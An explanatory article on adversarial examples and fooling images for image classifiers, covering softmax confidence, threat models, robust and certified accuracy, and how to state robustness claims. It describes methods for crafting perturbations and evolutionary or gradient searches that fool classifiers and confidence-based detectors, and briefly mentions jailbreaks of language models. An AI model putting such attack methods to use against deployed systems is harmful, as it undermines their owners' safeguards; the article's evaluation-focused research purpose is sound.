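# How to report adversarial robustness results, and how far claims about classifiers may reach

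## What adversarial examples and fooling images are

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. Usually the designer takes an ordinary input, such as a photograph, and makes a change that people don't notice but that completely changes the model's output. A fooling image is one that people do not recognise as anything on the model's list of labels, but that the model still labels with high confidence. It does not have to be made from an existing image. Most of the research concerns images, though the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists attacks on spam filters from 2004 among the early cases.

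The models discussed here are classifiers, which assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. Research on adversarial examples often uses three collections of labelled pictures. MNIST holds handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 holds small colour pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, in its usual form, holds about 1.3 million training photographs under 1,000 labels.

### From scores to confidences

The last step inside a typical classifier produces one raw score per label. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into confidences between 0 and 1:

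$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw score of label $k$, $K$ is the number of labels and $p_k$ is the confidence. The classifier predicts the label with the largest confidence, and that confidence is the figure people quote ("99% lion").

A classifier with three labels, lion, library and ostrich, might give a picture the scores 4, 1 and 0. Softmax takes the exponentials of the scores, 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and divides each by their sum, 58.3, so lion gets about 94%. Doubling the scores to 8, 2 and 0 raises lion to 99.7%. The scores are now further apart, but their ranking is the same and there is no new evidence of a lion in the picture. Engineers use this effect on purpose. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes dividing all the scores by a constant, the "temperature", before applying softmax. A temperature of 2 would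 lower the original 94% to 74%.

Subtracting the same amount from every score, by contrast, leaves the confidences unchanged. Scores of −10, −13 and −14 also give lion 94%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Three very low scores therefore can't signal that the image shows no lion, library or ostrich. The confidences must sum to one, and there is no output for "none of these". Valdenegro-Toro calls the underlying premise the closed set assumption. A model for cats and dogs, for example, works as if the world contained only cats and dogs. If it is given a picture of a teapot, the two confidences still add up to 100%. They might both be near 50%, which would suggest uncertainty, but nothing in the formula requires that.

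Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, measured how much it matters that softmax forces a classifier's confidences to sum to one. They fed 10,000 samples of random noise to digit classifiers and counted an error whenever any digit got more than 50% confidence. A network with softmax erred on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those errors. When they removed the constraint by replacing softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, the error rate fell to 68%. That rate is still very high, so the constraint can explain only part of the errors.

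Another part is how scores behave far from familiar data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that for a very common family of networks, multiplying almost any input by ever larger numbers drives the confidence in some label towards 100%. The mechanism is the same as in the doubling example. Far enough out, such a network behaves like a linear function, and the gaps between its scores grow in proportion to the input. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum.

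Designers can add a "none of these" class to a classifier. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitable extra class rules out arbitrarily high confidence far from the data. Training on rubbish examples is a weaker remedy. Goodfellow and colleagues got a network to make no errors on plain noise, then fooled it again by changing the noise one small step in a chosen direction.

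Even on ordinary pictures, a classifier's confidence may not match its chance of being right. A classifier is "calibrated" if, out of 100 predictions it makes at 80% confidence, about 80 are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one on a 100-class set of small pictures. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the newer network was more accurate but its confidence was well above its accuracy. "The classifier was 99% sure" therefore describes a softmax output, and a reader who takes it as the probability of being correct may be badly misled.

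### A small change to a real image

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Their best-known figure shows rows of three panels. The left panel is a photograph that AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled correctly. The middle panel shows the difference between the left and right panels, magnified ten times to make it visible. The right panel looks like the same photograph as the left, but AlexNet labelled every picture in that column "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues chose the photographs at random and did not select the successes afterwards. The average distortion over 64 such examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

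For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they searched for the smallest change $r$ such that the classifier labels $x + r$ as $l$ and every pixel of $x + r$ stays within the legal range. Solving that exactly is hard when the classifier is a neural network, so they instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the classifier's loss for the label $l$ (a number that measures how far its output is from that label). They adjusted the weighting until the label flipped with as little change as possible.

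Adversarial changes are damaging because a search selects them to cause errors. In tests by Szegedy and colleagues on MNIST, changes found this way, with a typical size of about 0.06, reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of the same size left the error rate at 2 to 3%, about the same as on clean digits. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits barely readable to people, but a network still classified half of them correctly.

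Goodfellow and colleagues offered an arithmetical explanation for this. A linear scoring rule, the simplest kind, multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every value by a small amount $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the effects add together and the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With weights of size 0.01 and a change of 8/255 to each value, the score rises by about 47, far more than the gaps of 3 and 4 in the lion example. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically shift the score by about 0.1. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same reasoning to apply. A fast attack that they built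 on this assumption made one digit-recognition network mislabel 89.4% of its test images.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that an input made to fool one model tends to fool others, which researchers call transfer. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. Inputs designed to fool the first network fooled the second 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of a similar size. When they enlarged the designed changes to 0.1, the rate rose to 43%, while the rate for noise of that size was 2.7%. Transfer was therefore not guaranteed, and it depended heavily on the size of the change.

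### An image that people cannot recognise

The name "fooling images" comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), the paper in which a classifier labelled white static a lion. Another of the paper's pictures shows red stitching on a white background, which an ImageNet classifier labelled a baseball with more than 99% confidence. Someone who hears the label first can see where it came from, but would never call the picture a baseball without hearing it.

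Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that such a classifier learns borders between labels, and that these borders divide the entire space of possible images, including the enormous part where no photograph falls. On this account, an image can be deep inside the region labeled baseball, far from any border, and still be nowhere near an image of a real baseball. It only needs the features that distinguish baseballs from the other 999 classes. The altered photograph that AlexNet classified as an ostrich, by contrast, is right beside a natural image, just across a border.

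Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) still give this explanation in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They note that classifiers learn to tell object classes from one another, but not necessarily from arbitrary non-objects, so they regard fooling images as a less direct test of whether people and models draw category boundaries in the same places.

If an adversarial example is broadly defined as any input designed to make a model err, a fooling image is one too. Separate names are still useful because most of the measures described below start from a real image with a correct label, and a fooling image has neither. A classifier could do very well on all of those measures and still label static with high confidence.

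### The attacker's budget and the threat model

An attacker who could change an image without limit could fool a classifier simply by replacing a photograph of a lion with one of a library. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated distance. For images, the usual distance is $\ell_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8, so a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. All 150,528 values may change at once. This budget remains a standard reference point. For example, *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) fixes one variant of its defence at 8/255, whatever budget the test uses.

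The budget means little without the distance measure. Another common choice, $\ell_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under $\ell_2$ with a budget of 8/255, an attacker who changed one value by 8 steps could not change any other.

The budget is one part of a threat model, the set of stated assumptions about the attacker under which a claim is meant to hold. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that even people with no interest in security should state one, because without it a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

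An attacker's goal may be any wrong label or a particular one, as with the ostriches. For a malware detector, the error that matters is usually a malicious program passing as harmless, and the reverse may not matter. An attacker's capabilities include the budget, or whatever constraint replaces it. A malware author can rewrite as much of a program as they like, provided it still does its harm, so a limit on the size of the change would not describe what they can do.

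A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can usually only send in inputs and look at the outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for the range in between, for example an attacker who knows the model's design but not its parameters. Black-box attackers can still build a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and rely on the resulting adversarial examples to fool the original model too. Carlini and colleagues write that resistance to white-box attacks implies resistance to black-box ones, but not the other way round. They hold that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle that cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century.

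An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. Such attacks matter because of gradient masking. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's loss fastest. Some defences disrupt the gradient without removing the adversarial examples, so standard attacks fail even though the model is still vulnerable.

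### Accuracy with and without an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. What a defender would like to know as well is how the classifier does when every input has been changed in the worst permitted way. Carlini and colleagues give a common formula for this:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x'), y\big)\right]$$

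For each input $x$ with correct label $y$, we consider every altered version $x'$ whose distance $D$ from $x$ is within the budget, and find the one on which the model $f$ has the highest loss $L$. We then average these highest losses over the inputs. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the average is the share of inputs on which an ideal attacker would succeed.

No one can compute the "max" by trying every permitted input. At 8/255 each value has up to 17 permitted settings, so there can be as many as $17^{150{,}528}$ combinations, a number with about 185,000 digits. Testers instead run attacks, which are searches for an $x'$ that the classifier mislabels, and report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly afterwards. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but an attack can also miss one that exists. Robust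 accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, and a stronger attack can only lower it.

Reznik and colleagues show the effect on 1,000 ImageNet images at a budget of 4/255. ResNet-101, a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks, had a clean accuracy of 71.0%. At the same budget, it kept 46.5% after a standard attack that takes 100 steps along the gradient, and 42.2% after AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The strongest of their four classifiers, Swin-L, went from 79.7% clean to 62.3% under AutoAttack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high robust accuracy may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the standard benchmark procedure cannot tell them apart.

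Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which someone has proved that no change within the budget alters the label. It is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The gap between them is often large.

### Why reporting norms arose

Two kinds of overstatement led researchers to write rules for reporting. First, people who built defences overstated how well they worked. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues wrote that "most papers that propose defenses are quickly shown to be incorrect", usually because the proposers had run only attacks that their defence stopped. NIST still describes the field as having a history of defences that pass weak tests and then fall to stronger attacks. Second, people who read about the attacks drew too much from memorable results, such as a classifier labelling a picture of something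 else as an ostrich. As early as 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues complained that people often took such results for a flaw of deep networks in particular. In their own experiments, a shallow classifier with no hidden layers mislabelled 99.9% of altered MNIST digits, and a model of the same simple kind gave confident labels to 59.8% of their noise samples.

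## Stating the claim before reporting the result

Nguyen and colleagues describe white static that gets the label "lion" in their abstract and "motorcycle" in their introduction. Many readers will conclude something like "neural networks think static is a lion", which doesn't specify which networks, how much static, or how hard someone had to search for it. An author can present such an experiment as a claim of any of four strengths, each of which needs different evidence and would be refuted by different findings.

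### Four strengths of claim

An existence claim states only that inputs of a certain kind exist, such as pictures that a model labels "lion" though people see no lion in them. One such picture is enough evidence, as long as other people can feed it to the same model and get the same output. A critic can refute the claim by showing that the model gives the picture a different label or that people do see a lion in it, but not by failing to find a second example.

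A rate claim states how often a classifier fails on inputs sampled in a stated way, so it needs a random sample. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a test for such claims. The analyst picks a distribution to sample from, a threshold for the failure rate, a margin of error and an acceptable chance of a wrong answer, and the test checks whether the rate is below the threshold. A new sample from the same distribution can refute a rate claim if its failure rate is clearly different, but a single failure can't.

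A tested claim states that no attack tried within a budget succeeded on more than a given share of inputs. Robust accuracy figures are claims of this kind. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) points out that a single adversarial example cannot refute them, because the reported figure already allows for some failures. A stronger attack within the same budget can refute them. The record of the earlier attacks would remain true, but it would no longer support the conclusion that most readers drew from it. Authors should therefore name the attacks they tried.

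A proved claim states that, for particular inputs, no change within the budget can alter the label. It needs a mathematical proof, and one counterexample within the budget refutes it. As Carlini and colleagues note, the proof gives no assurance about other inputs, which are the ones people care about.

Existence and rate claims usually report a weakness, while tested and proved claims usually report resistance to attack, so the lion sentence switches from the first to the second halfway down this table.

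| Claim | The lion sentence rewritten | Evidence needed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | AlexNet gives at least one image that people see as static the label "lion" with 99% confidence. | The image, the model and its output | A rerun with a different output, or people who see a lion |
| Rate | AlexNet labels x% of uniform random noise images "lion" with more than 50% confidence. | A random sample of such images | A new sample with a clearly different share |
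| Tested | With changes of up to 8/255, attacks A and B got the label "lion" on no more than x% of these static images. | Strong attacks on every image | An attack within 8/255 that succeeds on more of them |
| Proved | No change of up to 8/255 to any of these static images gets the label "lion". | A proof for every image | One such change |

An experiment that only searches for fooling images supports only the existence claim. Nguyen and colleagues made static-like pictures by starting from random pixel values and repeatedly altering them, keeping changes that raised AlexNet's confidence in a label. After 20,000 rounds, they had images with at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 labels, and the median confidence across all labels was 21.59%. The 45 in 1,000 is the success rate of that search after that many rounds. It isn't the share of static images that AlexNet labels confidently,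 since the search discarded images that scored badly. The failures on the other labels don't rule out fooling images for them, because a better search might have succeeded.

Showing that a classifier can make an error does not show how often it makes that error. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 1,000 noise images to a CIFAR-10 network, which gave 93.4% of them some label with more than 50% confidence. About half of those labels were "frog" and none were "airplane". When they moved noise images one step in the direction that raised the airplane confidence, 24.7% of the attempts produced a confident "airplane". The claim "this network labels noise an airplane" is therefore true if it means that such images exist, but the rate in the random sample was 0 in 1,000.

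A rate measured on noise also applies only to the kind of noise sampled, not to "static" in general. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a randomly selected input is "overwhelmingly likely to be processed incorrectly", but they had sampled only noise in which each value comes independently from a bell curve. Their digit network's average confidence on those samples must have been at least 91%. Hein and colleagues used smoothed noise, half of it made by shuffling the pixels of training images, and an ordinary digit network's average confidence on it was 46%. The networks differed too, so the noise may not explain the whole gap.

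Rate claims and tested claims can differ just as much. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about noise, and its average confidence on new noise images was 10%, the lowest possible with ten labels. They then searched around each noise image, changing each value by up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the average confidence rose to 98.5%. Including such searches in training lowered that average to 11.2%.

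That last figure still comes only from testing. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, built a classifier with provable limits on its confidence. Around each of 200 images of uniform noise, they computed a region in which no image can get more than 11% confidence, again with ten labels. They also attacked several classifiers inside those regions. On the digit task, the attack succeeded on 0% of the noise images against both their own classifier and a network trained with searches as Hein and colleagues had proposed, but only the result for their own classifier is guaranteed. On a task with 100 labels, the same attack succeeded against the search-trained network on 3.5% of the noise images.

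### Why a robustness claim needs a threat model

A threat model defines in advance which attacks count against a claim that a classifier is robust. Without one, the claim can be trivially false or impossible to refute. Suppose a critic fools the classifier by painting over half of a picture. If "robust" covers every possible attacker, the critic has refuted the claim, but the same trick would refute it for any classifier, and an attacker without limits could even alter the network's parameters. If the defender may instead reply that the attack was never meant to count, and say the same about every later attack, no experiment can ever refute the claim.

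*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) lists what an assessor has to specify before judging any evidence: what is being assessed (the model alone or the whole system around it), the behaviour that matters and its pass mark, and the conditions. A usable claim might be that a classifier keeps the correct label on at least 60% of a named test set when an attacker who knows the whole model changes each colour value by at most 4/255.

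According to Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, papers often omit two further details: whether the attacker can choose the starting image or must use a randomly chosen one, and whether the attacker or the defender moves first. A defender who moves second can collect the attacker's images and train a detector on them, while one who moves first needs a detector that withstands attacks designed against it. Several papers on detectors left this unclear, and Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have avoided a cycle in which researchers proposed detectors and others promptly broke them.

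Research on language models now has the same problem, but worse. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. Researchers almost always let the attacker use any prompt, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Taken literally, these rules would count asking a model to repeat a harmful text as a successful attack if the model complied, although this reveals no new weakness.

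### Three reasons for doing the research

Carlini and colleagues name three common motives for testing a classifier against adversarial examples, and what an author has to report depends on the motive.

If the concern is a real attacker, the report should cover who would gain from an error, what they can change, what they know about the model and whether they have an easier way to get what they want. It should also consider how much harm different errors do. For example, a spam filter that hides an important email does more harm than one that lets an advertisement through. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) urges researchers to look for real systems and specific harms instead of attacking imagined applications.

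Other researchers want to know how a system behaves in the worst case, whether or not anyone attacks it. Random testing is poor at finding rare failures. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, whereas an attack searches for one directly. An author studying the worst case needn't show that anyone has an incentive to attack, but should show that the permitted changes cover what the system's environment could produce. A claim about the failure rate may also be enough. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) argues that most applications tolerate some risk, so it is sufficient to show that the probability of failure is below a threshold.

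For the simplest models, a failure rate in random noise even determines how close the nearest failure is. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) works this out for a linear model that errs on a share $\mu$ of noisy copies of a picture. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the nearest error is at the distance

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $d$ is about 0.23. The noise itself typically moves a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, a distance of 5.54. The nearest error is thus more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy, even though 99% of the noisy copies cause no trouble.

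Averages can hide the worst inputs too. Jung and Szyller deliberately mislabelled 1% of a network's training pictures, choosing ones that seemed easy to push across a border between labels. After training the network to resist attacks, they looked for changes of up to 8/255 that would restore the true labels. They succeeded on 91.1% of the pictures whose wrong labels the network had learned, while an ordinary attack on correctly labelled pictures succeeded on 36.8%. The mislabelling was artificial, and restoring a true label may well be easier than removing one, so 91.1% is not a failure rate to expect in use. But the result suggests that an author interested in the worst case should report more than an average.

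The remaining motive is to compare machines with people. An author with this motive needs people's answers to the same images and the conditions in which they viewed them, because people who see an image only briefly seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples too. Nguyen and colleagues' work with static belongs mainly here. They also imagined someone using static to get past a face-recognition camera but did not test one, so their results support a claim about how machine and human vision differ, not a claim about security cameras.

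### What counts as breaking a defence

Carlini and colleagues say that an attack paper should test a defence under the threat model that its designers stated. In their example, a defence is claimed to resist changes with an $\ell_2$ size of up to 1.5. Fooling it by changing every value by just under 0.1 does not refute that claim, because on a CIFAR-10 picture that change has an $\ell_2$ size of about 5.5. They still consider such a finding important, since it suggests that the defence may be of limited use in practice.

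The leading MNIST defence at the time was designed to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and despite many attempts nobody had broken it within that limit. When Gilmer and colleagues changed the background pixels without limit and left the digits alone, its accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, usually within about six tries. These attacks did not disprove the stated claim, but they showed that the defence gave no protection against an attacker who could freely alter the background.

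This rule could reward defenders who make very narrow claims. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask them to justify the limits they place on the attacker and, if they present a defence as general, to test it against rotations, random noise and other changes.

### Whether small changes matter to real attackers

The MNIST experiment was part of a broader criticism. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers with much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example.

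Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but viewers will tolerate a cropped picture or one filmed off a television. A spammer can compose an image from scratch. Papers often mention an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars, but that attacker could instead knock the sign over or put a bag on it. The usual distance measures are also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a picture by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most pictures it is a large change under all of these measures.

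In the simplest attack that Gilmer and colleagues describe, the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Many of the defences they reviewed lowered clean accuracy, which makes this attack easier, so they argue that researchers should treat a loss of clean accuracy as a loss of security.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, set out a different view within the same paper. For security, he argued, it also matters how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and use it against other models. He suggested weighing the two accuracies by how often attackers turn up. If they supply a share $q$ of the inputs, the accuracy in use is

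$$(1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}} + q\,A_{\text{attack}}$$

In one comparison, a defended model was more accurate overall than an undefended one only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs. Readers can calculate this threshold if the author reports clean and adversarial accuracy for the same model.

Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, accept that the small-change threat model is "highly limited". But they argue that it is well defined, which makes principled work on defences easier, and that a classifier which fails this test will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. Rando and colleagues likewise call it a necessary but not sufficient condition that let researchers compare methods, but add that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved.

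The argument from necessity works if a real attacker can make every change that the test allows. The boxing pirate can, because they control every pixel. Someone at the roadside with a few stickers can't set individual pixel values, and a malware author can't alter bytes that the program needs to run, so for them a failed test is weaker evidence of danger. Passing the test is also weak evidence of safety from any of these attackers, as the scribbled backgrounds showed. A small-change result can therefore support the claim that a classifier resists changes of up to 8/255, but not the claim that it is secure. Gilmer and colleagues ask authors either to model what a real attacker could do or to justify the small-change test on grounds other than security.

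## Presenting images made from noise or static

The static that AlexNet labelled a lion came from a search, not a random sample. Randomly sampled noise gives quite different results, which also depend on how the noise is generated. An author who shows such an image therefore has to explain how it was made.

### The search, step by step

Nguyen and colleagues used two publicly available trained networks from the Caffe software package. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, got 42.6% of ordinary test photographs wrong on its first choice of label. LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits, got 0.94% wrong. The search left both networks unchanged and used only their confidences, so an attacker with black-box access to those confidences could have run it too.

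The search was an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites. It keeps an archive with one place for each label (1,000 places for ImageNet), and each place holds the image that has so far earned the highest confidence for that label. It then repeats three steps:

1. Pick an image from the archive at random and make random changes to it.
2. Feed the changed image to the network and read off the confidence for every label.
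3. Wherever the changed image beats the current holder of a place, put it there instead.

An image can therefore become the highest-scoring one for a label even if its ancestors scored badly for that label. Related labels often ended up with similar images. In one run, for example, much the same pattern received high confidence for three kinds of lizard.

One of the two image encodings, the direct encoding, stored each pixel separately. For AlexNet, an image had 256 by 256 pixels, each with three whole numbers for hue, saturation and brightness. All 196,608 numbers started at random values from 0 to 255. At first, each number had a 10% chance of changing when the algorithm altered an image, and this chance halved every 1,000 generations. Nothing connected a pixel to its neighbours, so the results looked like static.

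The indirect encoding stores a formula instead of pixels. The search alters this formula, which takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Its building blocks include sine waves, which repeat a pattern across the image, and bell curves, which can make the left half mirror the right. One mutation can therefore change the whole picture, and the results are regular patterns such as the red stitching that AlexNet labelled a baseball. On the website PicBreeder, people had already used this encoding to breed pictures that both they and AlexNet could recognise. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures too, and write that they did not set out to make fooling images.

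### What the two encodings produced

On MNIST, every run of the direct search had, within 50 generations, produced images that LeNet classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. By 200 generations, the median confidence was 99.99% with either encoding.

On ImageNet, the two encodings gave very different results. The static-like images reached a median confidence of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although confidence was at least 99% for 45 labels. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after only 5,000 generations, and many of them reached 99.99%. Both medians come from five runs.

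For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence on the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set was 60.3%. The median was 86.7% for the photographs it labelled correctly and 33.7% for those it mislabelled. AlexNet was thus about as confident about a typical patterned image as about a typical correctly labelled photograph, and less confident about a typical static-like image than about a typical mislabelled photograph.

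Someone who reads only the abstract could think the results for static are stronger than they are, because it mentions 99.99% confidence and gives static labelled as a lion as the example. In the results, the 99.99% figure applies to the digits, the patterned images and a third set made by following the gradient. For static on ImageNet, confidence was at least 99%, and only for those 45 labels.

The low median for static may also be due more to the search than to AlexNet. If the mutation rate kept halving to the end, fewer than one mutation in twenty would have changed any number in the image during the last 1,000 generations, so the search would have practically stopped. Following the gradient worked much better. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet picture plus very faint noise, changed the pixels in whatever direction raised the confidence for a chosen label, and reached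 99.99% confidence for mostly unrecognisable images. They show this result for 20 labels, which doesn't establish that every label has such an image.

A search can also fail because some labels are similar. AlexNet's confidence in the patterned images was lowest for cats and dogs, of which ImageNet has many breeds. Nguyen and colleagues consider whether AlexNet was harder to fool on these classes because it was trained on more pictures of cats and dogs. They also consider whether an image that raises AlexNet's score for Japanese spaniel also raises its score for Blenheim spaniel. Softmax would then divide the confidence between the two breeds, and neither would get a high figure, though the total for all dog breeds may be close to 100%.

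Random noise images that weren't found by a search get far less than 99% confidence on at least one ImageNet classifier. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) reports a test of Inception-v4, a later network than AlexNet, on 100 such images. The label with the highest average confidence was "kite", at 8.4%, followed by "envelope", at 3.1%. The top five labels together got 19.6%. The figure for "kite" is still far above the 0.1% that each label would get if confidence were spread evenly. Because the networks differ, this comparison doesn't cleanly measure how much the search added.

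### Retraining on the fooling images

One remedy is to retrain the network with its fooling images labeled as a separate class. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with patterned images, and after each retraining they searched for new images that would fool the retrained network. Testing it on the old images would mostly have shown whether it had memorized them.

For MNIST, they added an eleventh label with 6,000 fooling images, then 1,000 more in each further round, until they had 15 networks. The search achieved a median confidence of 99.99% against the first network and 99.15% against the last. In between, the median fell as low as 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh but recovered each time, so they could have reported a modest success if they had stopped at the fourth.

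"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" reports retraining an ImageNet classifier once, with 9,000 fooling images added under a 1,001st label. The classifier's median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs did not suffer. The new label had about seven times as many images as an ordinary one, and retraining did not prevent fooling without the extra images.

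The drop to 11.7% on ImageNet is evidence of resistance to one encoding, after one round of retraining. It doesn't show how the retrained network would handle static or a search along the gradient. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the network had simply learned to spot the style of the patterned images, which differ more from photographs than from handwritten digits. They tested this on 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder, and the retrained network put 45 of them under the new label, although it had never seen pictures like them.

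Networks trained to resist small changes to real images can still assign high confidence to images made from noise. In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) tested the leading defended networks of the time for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They started from noise and took 100 steps along the gradient towards each of the ten labels. Every label reached 100% confidence on both the defended and undefended networks. Confidence was lower, between 28.6% and 53.6%, on a much smaller CIFAR-10 network trained with a strong penalty on large weights. But that network's clean accuracy was only 56%, which a report of its resistance to fooling images should also state.

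### Noise without a search

Goodfellow and colleagues thought the evolutionary search was "overkill", except perhaps on ImageNet. They tested MNIST classifiers on 10,000 noise images made without any search, drawing each of the 784 pixel values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They counted an error whenever a classifier's confidence in any digit was above 50%. By that measure, the noise fooled a deep network almost every time and a simple linear model more than half the time.

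A radial basis function (RBF) network erred on 0% of the noise images. Its response is strongest when an input is close to stored reference points and fades to zero with distance. Random noise is far from every reference point, so no digit gets much confidence. The RBF network also had lower confidence on real digits, averaging 60.6% on clean test images, and Goodfellow and colleagues write that such networks do not generalise very well.

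The 50% threshold affects all of these results. It is five times an even share with ten labels but 500 times with 1,000 labels, so an error rate on ImageNet would not be comparable. A classifier whose highest confidence was 49% on every sample would have an error rate of zero. Readers can judge the threshold's effect only if the author reports the whole distribution of confidences, or at least results at several thresholds.

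The errors were also spread very unevenly over the labels. The deep MNIST network labeled 45.3% of its misjudged samples as 5 and none as 8. On CIFAR-10, five labels never came up, including "airplane" and "truck".

Yet when Goodfellow and colleagues moved fresh noise samples one step along the gradient for "truck", they succeeded every time, as they did for "frog", the most common label in the random test. The success rate averaged 75.3% over all ten labels and was lowest for "airplane". A random test and a targeted search can therefore rank the labels differently.

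This quick method makes the evolutionary search look unnecessary on CIFAR-10, but the search may still be needed on ImageNet. Goodfellow and colleagues expected their success rate to fall with more labels, since a step towards one label may also raise the probability of another.

Searched and unsearched noise also differ in how easily a filter can catch them. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that a CIFAR-10 network gave Gaussian noise, drawn from a bell curve, an average confidence of 77%. But if we pick one correctly labelled real picture and one noise image at random, the real picture gets the higher confidence about 97% of the time. Rejecting images with low confidence would therefore remove much of this noise.

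A confidence threshold would not remove fooling images, because the evolutionary search that makes them selects for high confidence. *A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reused this search to make 10,000 images with at least 99.99% confidence for LeNet, and another 10,000 with at least 99.9% confidence for two kinds of larger network. Detectors that relied on confidence accepted most of these images as ordinary inputs. An author who has tested a detector only on random noise should not claim that it detects fooling images.

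### Whether the noise samples are valid images

Goodfellow and colleagues report that their MNIST pixel values range from 0 to 1. In a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, half of the values fall below that range and another 16% fall above it, so only about a third of the values in a typical sample are valid. Probably none of the 10,000 samples was an image that a file could store or a screen could display.

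This disqualifies the samples if the claim is about pictures that someone could show to a digit reader, but not if it is about the mathematical function that the network computes, for which any list of 784 numbers is a fair input. The objection is weaker for CIFAR-10, because networks often receive its pictures after preprocessing that centres the values on zero, which makes negative numbers normal. Even so, Goodfellow and colleagues describe preprocessing that gave the real pictures a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 would be about twice as spread out.

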